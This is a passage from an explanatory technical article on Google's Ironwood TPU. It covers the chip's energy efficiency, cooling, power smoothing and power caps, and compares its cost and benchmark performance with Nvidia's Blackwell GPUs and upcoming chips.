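The same data allow a rough check of the Trillium claim. Including manufacturing, and this time crediting Google's clean energy purchases, Trillium's emissions were 125 grams per 10¹⁸ operations in January 2026. Jouppi and colleagues give 265 grams for v5p and a total 3.7 times lower for Ironwood, or about 72 grams. Trillium's emissions per operation were therefore about 1.7 times Ironwood's. That is close to Google's "nearly 2x", but the comparison again counts FP8 and BF16 operations equally, and the two chips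 do different kinds of work.

The study also leaves several things out:

- It excludes racks, network equipment, and separate storage and computing systems. The optical switches are therefore missing, though on TPU v4 they used little power.
- It doesn't subtract work that a job loses when a machine fails.
- It compares whatever jobs happened to run on each chip, and a different mix of jobs can change the result. In October 2024 the location-based figure for v5p was 605 grams, 15% lower than in January 2026. Part of that difference may come from changes in the grid average or in the statistical adjustment.

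Energy per operation also differs from energy per task. Schneider and colleagues ran the same two training jobs on TPU v5e and Trillium. For one job, emissions on Trillium were 43% lower per operation but only 27% lower per training step. Neither the 2026 paper nor the blog post includes such a test for Ironwood. Huang and Patterson partly credit mixture-of-experts models for the improvement, but these models save energy mainly by needing fewer operations per token. By Schneider and colleagues' reasoning, that should leave emissions per operation roughly unchanged.

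### Voltage, frequency and cooling

The talk also covered features that affect how much power the chips use and when. One, dynamic voltage and frequency scaling, adjusts a chip's supply voltage and clock speed while it runs. A chip can run at a lower voltage when its clock is slower, and the energy it uses each time a circuit switches is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage. Reducing the voltage by 10% therefore saves about 19% of the switching energy for the same work, although it takes longer. Google has not published Ironwood's range of voltages or clock speeds.

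Ironwood's liquid cooling also adapts to the load. Pumps send water through copper plates mounted on the chips, and heat exchangers transfer the heat to the data center's own water supply. The four chips on a tray receive water in parallel, and a valve controls the flow, much as a server varies its fan speed. *Evolution of Google's IT Liquid Cooling* (Padilla and Iyengar, 2025) shows that TPU v4 already had these valves. In TPU v3, the water warmed up as it passed from one chip to the next, so engineers had to design the loop around the last and hottest chip.

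Liquid cooling saves power. The pumps for TPU v3 used less than 5% of the electricity that fans would have needed to remove the same heat. By the end of 2024, Google had more than a gigawatt of liquid-cooled equipment.

### Smoothing megawatt swings

Large training jobs make a data center's power use rise and fall sharply. As *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025) explains, the processors all calculate at the same time and then wait while they exchange results. A processor can draw close to its TDP while calculating and little more than its idle power while exchanging results.

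Gan and Ranganathan (2025) report in *Balance of power* that Google's clusters have power swings of tens of megawatts, which can recur every few seconds for weeks or months. The swings strain transformers and generators, wear out backup batteries, and can breach Google's contracts with electricity suppliers. The chips also heat up and cool down with each swing, which can warp their packages.

Google's remedy, called Project Smoothie in the Hot Chips slides, uses the TPU compiler to find the points in a program where chips wait for one another and to spread the activity of the main computing units more evenly around them. In Gan and Ranganathan's test, the power swings shrank by nearly half and the temperature swings fell from about 20°C to about 10°C. Performance dropped by less than 1% and average power rose slightly, so smoothing slightly lowers performance per watt.

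The test appeared six months before the talk, and Gan and Ranganathan don't name the chip. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy said that Ironwood supports smoothing in both hardware and software, but their graph of the swings has placeholders instead of megawatt values. The compiler method also doesn't yet cover the largest swings, which occur when a whole job starts or stops. In February 2025, Google was still considering a gradual ramp for those.

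### Power caps and the 30% target

Operators normally have to reserve enough power for every chip to draw its maximum at once. This rarely happens, so much of the reserved power goes unused. A data center could hold more chips if it reserved less power for each one, provided that something keeps their combined draw within the total reserved.

Ironwood racks have a power cap that responds in under 15 milliseconds, according to Makhija's slides. The slides list a baseline TDP for periods longer than a second and a higher one for bursts of about 100 milliseconds. Once triggered, throttling lasts 120 seconds. A job that triggers it often would lose a lot of time, particularly if thousands of other chips have to wait for the slow rack.

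Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy described such controls as "knobs" and the data center's power management software as the "brain" that sets them. Together, they should give each data center 30% more throughput from the same power budget. A data center could achieve this by installing 30% more chips and running each on 77% of the power without slowing it down. If the lower power limit slowed the chips, it would need even more of them.

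*Towards Ultra Scale Energy Efficiency*, a December 2025 slide deck on TPU efficiency from the Compute Energy Nexus Workshop, outlines two methods. The first is to set a power limit for each job, since a job that spends its time waiting for memory loses little speed at a lower limit. The second is to reserve an amount of power between the average and the worst case, and to distribute jobs so that their peaks don't coincide in one place.

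The 30% figure was a target when Google presented it, and the slides don't define the baseline. Google does not appear to have published any result for it since.

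## How analysts compared Ironwood with Nvidia's Blackwell

Google's slides included no figures for rival chips, so outside analysts made the comparison with Nvidia. Nvidia was then selling its Blackwell generation of graphics processing units (GPUs) in several forms. B200 GPUs come in servers of eight. The GB200 NVL72 is a rack that connects 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 CPUs. The GB300 NVL72 is a similar rack with Blackwell Ultra GPUs, which have more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic.

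| Per chip | Ironwood | B200 | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FP8, dense (petaFLOPS) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Peak FP4, dense (petaFLOPS) | none | 9 | 10 | 15 |
| Memory | 192 GiB | 180 GB | 186 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 7.4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Maximum power (watts) | about 1,085 (estimate) | not listed | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| Chips in one fast network | 9,216 | 8 | 72 | 72 |

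The figures in the B200 column are Nvidia's DGX B200 totals divided by eight. Most of the other Blackwell figures are derived the same way from Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 specifications, and the power limits come from Nvidia's technical post on Blackwell Ultra. "Dense" means the chip performs every multiplication. Nvidia also advertises "sparse" peaks, which assume that the hardware skips zeros in a model whose weights contain them in a regular pattern. In FP8, the sparse figure is twice the dense one.

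Ironwood is slightly ahead of B200 in FP8 and about 8% behind GB200 in both FP8 and memory bandwidth. The largest difference is in the size of the network. TrendForce, a market research firm, cited a Tom's Hardware comparison in which an Ironwood pod delivers 42.5 FP8 exaFLOPS and a GB300 rack delivers 0.36. But the pod has 128 times as many chips, and Nvidia's customers join many racks over slower networks. Within a rack, each Blackwell GPU has 1,800 GB/s of link bandwidth, counting both directions, compared with Ironwood's 1,200. Nvidia's links also run through switches, so data doesn't have to hop from chip to chip as it does in Ironwood's torus network.

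In April 2025, Google itself compared Ironwood with El Capitan, the world's fastest supercomputer, and said a full superpod had more than 24 times its computing power. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* (2026) repeated the figure. Dividing the superpod's 42.5 exaFLOPS by 24 gives about 1.8 exaFLOPS, close to El Capitan's result on a benchmark that uses 64-bit numbers. Google's figure for Ironwood counted 8-bit operations, so the ratio doesn't show how the two machines would compare on the same work.

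### The case for Blackwell

Blackwell can calculate in FP4, which Ironwood can't. This doubles the peak speed of a GB200 GPU and triples that of a GB300. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so Nvidia's version of the format, NVFP4, adds a shared 8-bit scaling factor for every block of 16 numbers and another factor for the whole array. Each number then takes up about

4 + 8 ÷ 16 = 4.5 bits,

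which is why Nvidia gives the memory saving over FP8 as 1.8 times instead of two. The saving also speeds up decode. Nvidia puts the difference in accuracy from FP8 at often less than about 1%.

In April 2025, xpu.pub judged that FP4 gave Nvidia the lead in peak operations per watt, and Nvidia's power limits support this. A GB200 GPU reaches 8.3 teraFLOPS per watt in FP4 and a GB300 GPU 10.7, against roughly 4.25 for Ironwood in FP8. Nvidia's lead depends on customers using FP4, because in FP8 the GB200 reaches only 4.2 and the GB300 3.6. Ironwood's figure may also include hosts and pumps, while Nvidia's limits are for the GPU alone. A complete B200 server, at up to 14.3 kilowatts, reaches about 2.5 teraFLOPS per watt in FP8.

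GB300's 288 GB of memory is a more general advantage because it leaves room for larger models or more users' KV caches. Blackwell also reached the market about a year before Ironwood became generally available, according to Patel and colleagues.

Most AI developers write in PyTorch, which Nvidia's CUDA platform has supported for years. Like Ironwood, a Blackwell GPU has two dies, but they share a coherent cache and appear to the programmer as one processor. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues described PyTorch on TPUs as a poor substitute for the GPU version. Google hadn't published the source code of its TPU compiler or its software for training across several pods, and users were frustrated that they couldn't find out why their programs failed. Google had begun work on a proper PyTorch version, mainly for Meta. The Next Platform had reached a similar view in April, calling Nvidia's platform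 "arguably the best and most complete" but not the cheapest.

Nvidia's shares fell by more than 2.5% after The Information reported that Google was offering TPUs to Meta and large financial institutions for use in their own data centers. Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia responded on X on November 25, 2025, saying it was "delighted by Google's success" but "a generation ahead of the industry", with the only platform that runs every AI model everywhere. The post, which Windows Central also quotes, also claimed greater performance, versatility and fungibility than ASICs, chips designed for a particular kind of work.

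The claim about versatility is well founded. The claim of being "a generation ahead" is harder to defend, because the two chips have nearly equal FP8 performance and memory bandwidth, and similar memory capacity except in the case of GB300. It does hold for FP4, which Google's TPUs support only from the generation after Ironwood.

### What an Ironwood chip costs

SemiAnalysis bases its case for Ironwood on price. Patel and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that an Ironwood chip's total cost of ownership (TCO), including its share of the network, was about 44% lower for Google than a GB200's. The main reason is that Google pays less in supplier margins. It pays a substantial margin to Broadcom, which helps design the TPU, but Nvidia sells at about four times its costs and earns its margin on the processors, switches and cables in the rack as well as on the GPUs.

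Outside customers also pay Google's margin. Based on an estimated rent of $1.60 per chip-hour for Anthropic, Patel and colleagues put the cost to these customers at up to about 30% below GB200 and 41% below GB300. That implies about $2.30 per chip-hour for GB200 and $2.70 for GB300. Patel and colleagues think Anthropic's price is at the lower end of what Google charges, so smaller customers probably save less.

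Large buyers can also get better terms from Nvidia. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI cut the cost of its Nvidia fleet by about 30% before installing any TPUs, because Nvidia prefers investing in important customers to lowering its prices. A 30% discount on GB300 would reduce Ironwood's cost advantage from 41% to about 16%.

### The claim of 52% lower training costs

Patel and colleagues estimated that Anthropic would pay 52% less for each useful training operation on Ironwood than on Nvidia's GB300. Useful operations are the calculations a model requires, and the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into them is called model FLOPs utilization (MFU). The rest is lost to waiting for memory, communication and other overhead.

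They assumed an MFU of 40% for Ironwood and 30% for GB300. The cost per useful operation is the hourly cost divided by peak speed times MFU, so Ironwood's cost relative to GB300 is

0.59 × (5.0 ÷ 4.614) × (30 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.48.

The first factor is the 41% lower hourly cost, the second corrects for Ironwood's lower peak, and the third is the assumed difference in utilization. If both chips reached 30%, the last factor would be 1 and the saving would fall to 36%. Ironwood breaks even with GB300 at an MFU of

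30% × 0.59 × (5.0 ÷ 4.614) ≈ 19%.

The break-even point is more persuasive than the 52% saving because Ironwood would have to perform far worse than GB300 to lose its cost advantage. The break-even point still depends on the estimated prices, however. Against GB200, the same method gives a saving of 43%, or 24% if utilization is equal.

The 30% is a rule of thumb for GPU training, and the 40% is what Patel and colleagues believe a customer with Anthropic's engineers could achieve. They give no measurement of Ironwood. They mainly argue that Nvidia calculates its peaks at a clock speed the chips can't sustain within their power limits. Blackwell reached only 70-odd percent of its peak even in tests designed to multiply matrices as fast as possible. They argue that Google had little reason to exaggerate because it built TPUs mostly for itself.

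That argument is plausible, but Ironwood has dynamic voltage and frequency scaling too, so its clock may also slow down under heavy load.

### Sales to outside customers

For years Google only rented out TPUs. With Ironwood it began selling them, and Anthropic became the largest outside customer. According to Patel and colleagues, Anthropic is buying 400,000 of its planned one million chips and renting the other 600,000 through Google Cloud. Broadcom delivers the purchased chips in finished racks worth about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip, for Anthropic to run in its own facilities. Patel and colleagues estimate the rental deal at $42 billion, which would pay for about five years of continuous use at $1.60 per chip per hour.

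The Next Web reported that Anthropic's agreement had grown by April 2026 to 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity, due to come online in 2027. In November 2026, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) also named Oracle, OpenAI and Meta as TPU customers.

Anthropic's TPU orders are good evidence that Ironwood's price and performance are competitive, because Anthropic has people who know TPUs well and also uses Nvidia and Amazon chips. But Google is a major investor in Anthropic, and buyers also choose TPUs to reduce their dependence on Nvidia.

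### The first outside test

On September 7, 2026, Ibarra and colleagues published the first third-party inference results for Ironwood, using SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark. They ran Qwen3.5 397B, an open mixture-of-experts model, in FP8 on Ironwood, B200 and B300 (the Blackwell Ultra GPU in an eight-GPU server). Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. The same chips handled prefill and decode, and none of the systems used speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead.

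The price of a token depends on how fast each user wants an answer. Serving many users at once makes tokens cheap but slows down each user's answer. Ibarra and colleagues therefore compared costs at equal speeds. At 100 tokens per second for each user, a million tokens cost:

| | Cost per million tokens | Ironwood's saving |
|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | $0.181 | – |
| B200 | $0.222 | 19% |
| B300 | $0.276 | 34% |

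These prices count prompt tokens too, which make up about eight ninths of the total.

Ironwood's advantage was largest under heavy load, with 256 requests in progress and about 20 tokens per second for each user. At that load, it delivered 50% more tokens per dollar than B200 and 96% more than B300. Its throughput was also slightly higher, at 9,364 tokens per second per chip, compared with 8,903 for B200 and 8,925 for B300. But users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for an answer to begin, compared with 3.8 on B200 and 2.4 on B300.

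Most of Ironwood's advantage came from its lower price. A 5% lead in speed can produce 50% more tokens per dollar only if Ironwood's assumed hourly cost is about 30% below B200's. At 100 tokens per second per user, the same price ratio implies that each Ironwood chip handled roughly 14% fewer tokens than a B200. Ibarra and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia's GPUs are faster over most of the range. B200 was also cheaper in a small part of that range, around a median response time of 30 seconds.

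The comparison with B300 is less informative. Customers pay extra for B300's faster FP4 and larger memory, but its peak FP8 performance is the same as B200's. B300's price therefore includes hardware that an FP8 test can't fully use.

### How the price assumptions affect the result

SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* distinguishes Google's cost for an Ironwood chip, an estimated $1.03 per hour, from a customer's cost. Using Google's cost instead of the customer's raises Ironwood's advantage under heavy load from 50% to 77% over B200 and from 96% to 130% over B300. These figures imply a customer cost of about $1.21 per hour.

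That is well below the $1.60 from November 2025, because the test's figure assumes a large AI lab that buys its TPUs, while the earlier one was for renting them. At $1.60, the cost at 100 tokens per second per user would rise from $0.181 to about $0.24, more than the B200's $0.222. This isn't a fair comparison either, because a company renting B200s would also pay a cloud provider's margin. But it shows that the normal price difference between buying and renting can change the ranking.

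SemiAnalysis made both estimates with a cost model that it sells by subscription. Only subscribers can see the full breakdown, so other readers can't check it.

### Where Nvidia still led

Ibarra and colleagues report that Nvidia kept its lead when its GPUs ran in FP4. They left FP4 out of their main comparison because it lowers the quality of the model's answers. Customers who can accept the small loss in quality that Nvidia describes would need the FP4 result instead of the FP8 one.

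Nvidia also did better with disaggregated serving, which uses separate groups of chips for prefill and decode. When one chip does both, a long new prompt can hold up the answers it is already generating. Separating the two avoids this and lets operators tune each group for its own bottleneck. Google had served Gemini this way for years, but its software for outside customers wasn't ready.

Ibarra and colleagues therefore compared a GB300 NVL72 with separate groups to Ironwood without them. Performance per dollar was close at low and high response times, but GB300's was about 30% higher at intermediate ones. This comparison used Google's internal cost for Ironwood. With the customer cost from the main test, GB300's advantage would be about 50%.

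### One model and a preview version

Google chose the model, Qwen3.5, and the choice of model matters more for TPUs than for GPUs. A GPU works on small blocks, so it loses little performance on model dimensions that would leave much of Ironwood's matrix units idle. Ibarra and colleagues write that a model with awkward dimensions needs new low-level code before a TPU can even match a GPU, and they consider it rational for Google to start with models that suit the hardware. One good result with Qwen3.5 is therefore weak evidence of how Ironwood would perform on, for example, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose attention layers use blocks only 64 numbers wide.

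The software was a preview of TorchTPU, Google's PyTorch system, which was in private beta. Engineers had spent hundreds of hours optimizing it for this model, and some changes targeted the benchmark's settings. One set of adjustments raised throughput by 13% with four requests in progress. Customers with a different model may not get the same performance immediately, but the software was new and likely to improve.

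Independent evidence was scarce. MLPerf is an industry benchmark in which companies submit results on common tasks. In April 2025, xpu.pub complained that Google submitted too few results for a useful comparison. On November 16, Google (2026) announced 10 results in the MLPerf Training v6.1 round, covering both Ironwood and Nvidia's Grace Blackwell. These results add evidence on training speed, but not on the cost of inference.

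### The November 2026 tests

Shan and colleagues published a broader set of results on November 5, again for SemiAnalysis. Their AgentX benchmark imitates AI agents, which have long exchanges and reuse most of the earlier text at every step. It covered four models:

- With GLM-5.2 in FP8, Ironwood delivered 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X. Nvidia was still ahead when it used FP4.
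- With Qwen3.5 and disaggregated serving, Ironwood beat GB300 in FP8 at every speed and was about level with GB300 in FP4.
- With Kimi K3, Ironwood was competitive with the GB300 rack and delivered 1.15 to 2.5 times as many tokens per dollar as GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X.
- With Meta's Muse Spark Open, which Meta designed with GPUs in mind, Ironwood was competitive.

The last two models have 4-bit weights. Ironwood has no FP4 arithmetic, but it can still save time by reading the smaller weights from memory and converting them before multiplying.

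These results answer two of the objections to the September test. They cover more models, and the disadvantage in disaggregated serving disappeared for Qwen3.5. Inferact and RadixArk, outside developers of open-source serving software, submitted the Kimi and Muse Spark results, although both work closely with Google. The prices still come from SemiAnalysis.

According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia responded by working nights and weekends to improve its Qwen3.5 result. Its first new submission, on GB300 in FP4, was still 1.64 times worse per dollar than Ironwood in FP8 over most of the range. The analysts thought Nvidia could regain a slight lead in FP4 with more work, but not in FP8 for certain models. Three weeks later, *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reported that both TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 were matching or beating GB300 on the cost of generating tokens.

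### The next generation

Google has split its eighth TPU generation into two chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. TPU 8i supports FP4 natively, which removes Ironwood's main disadvantage against Blackwell. It also has three times Ironwood's on-chip memory and twice its link bandwidth. TPU 8t keeps the torus network, but TPU 8i replaces it with one called Boardfly. This cuts the longest route among about 1,000 chips from 16 hops to seven, which should help mixture-of-experts models.

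Nvidia's preliminary specifications for Rubin, its successor to Blackwell, list 17.5 petaFLOPS of dense FP8 per GPU, 288 GB of memory and 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth. That is 3.8 times Ironwood's FP8 peak and three times its bandwidth. Ibarra and colleagues expect TPU 8i to be competitive with Rubin, but they had no test results for it in September.

Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, reported in July that engineering samples of Rubin running the DeepSeek R1 model delivered 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of a GB200 rack and five times the performance per dollar. The largest advantage Shan and colleagues listed for Ironwood over any Blackwell chip was 2.7 times. The tests used different models, but if production systems perform nearly as well as the samples, Rubin will be cheaper to run than Ironwood for many customers.
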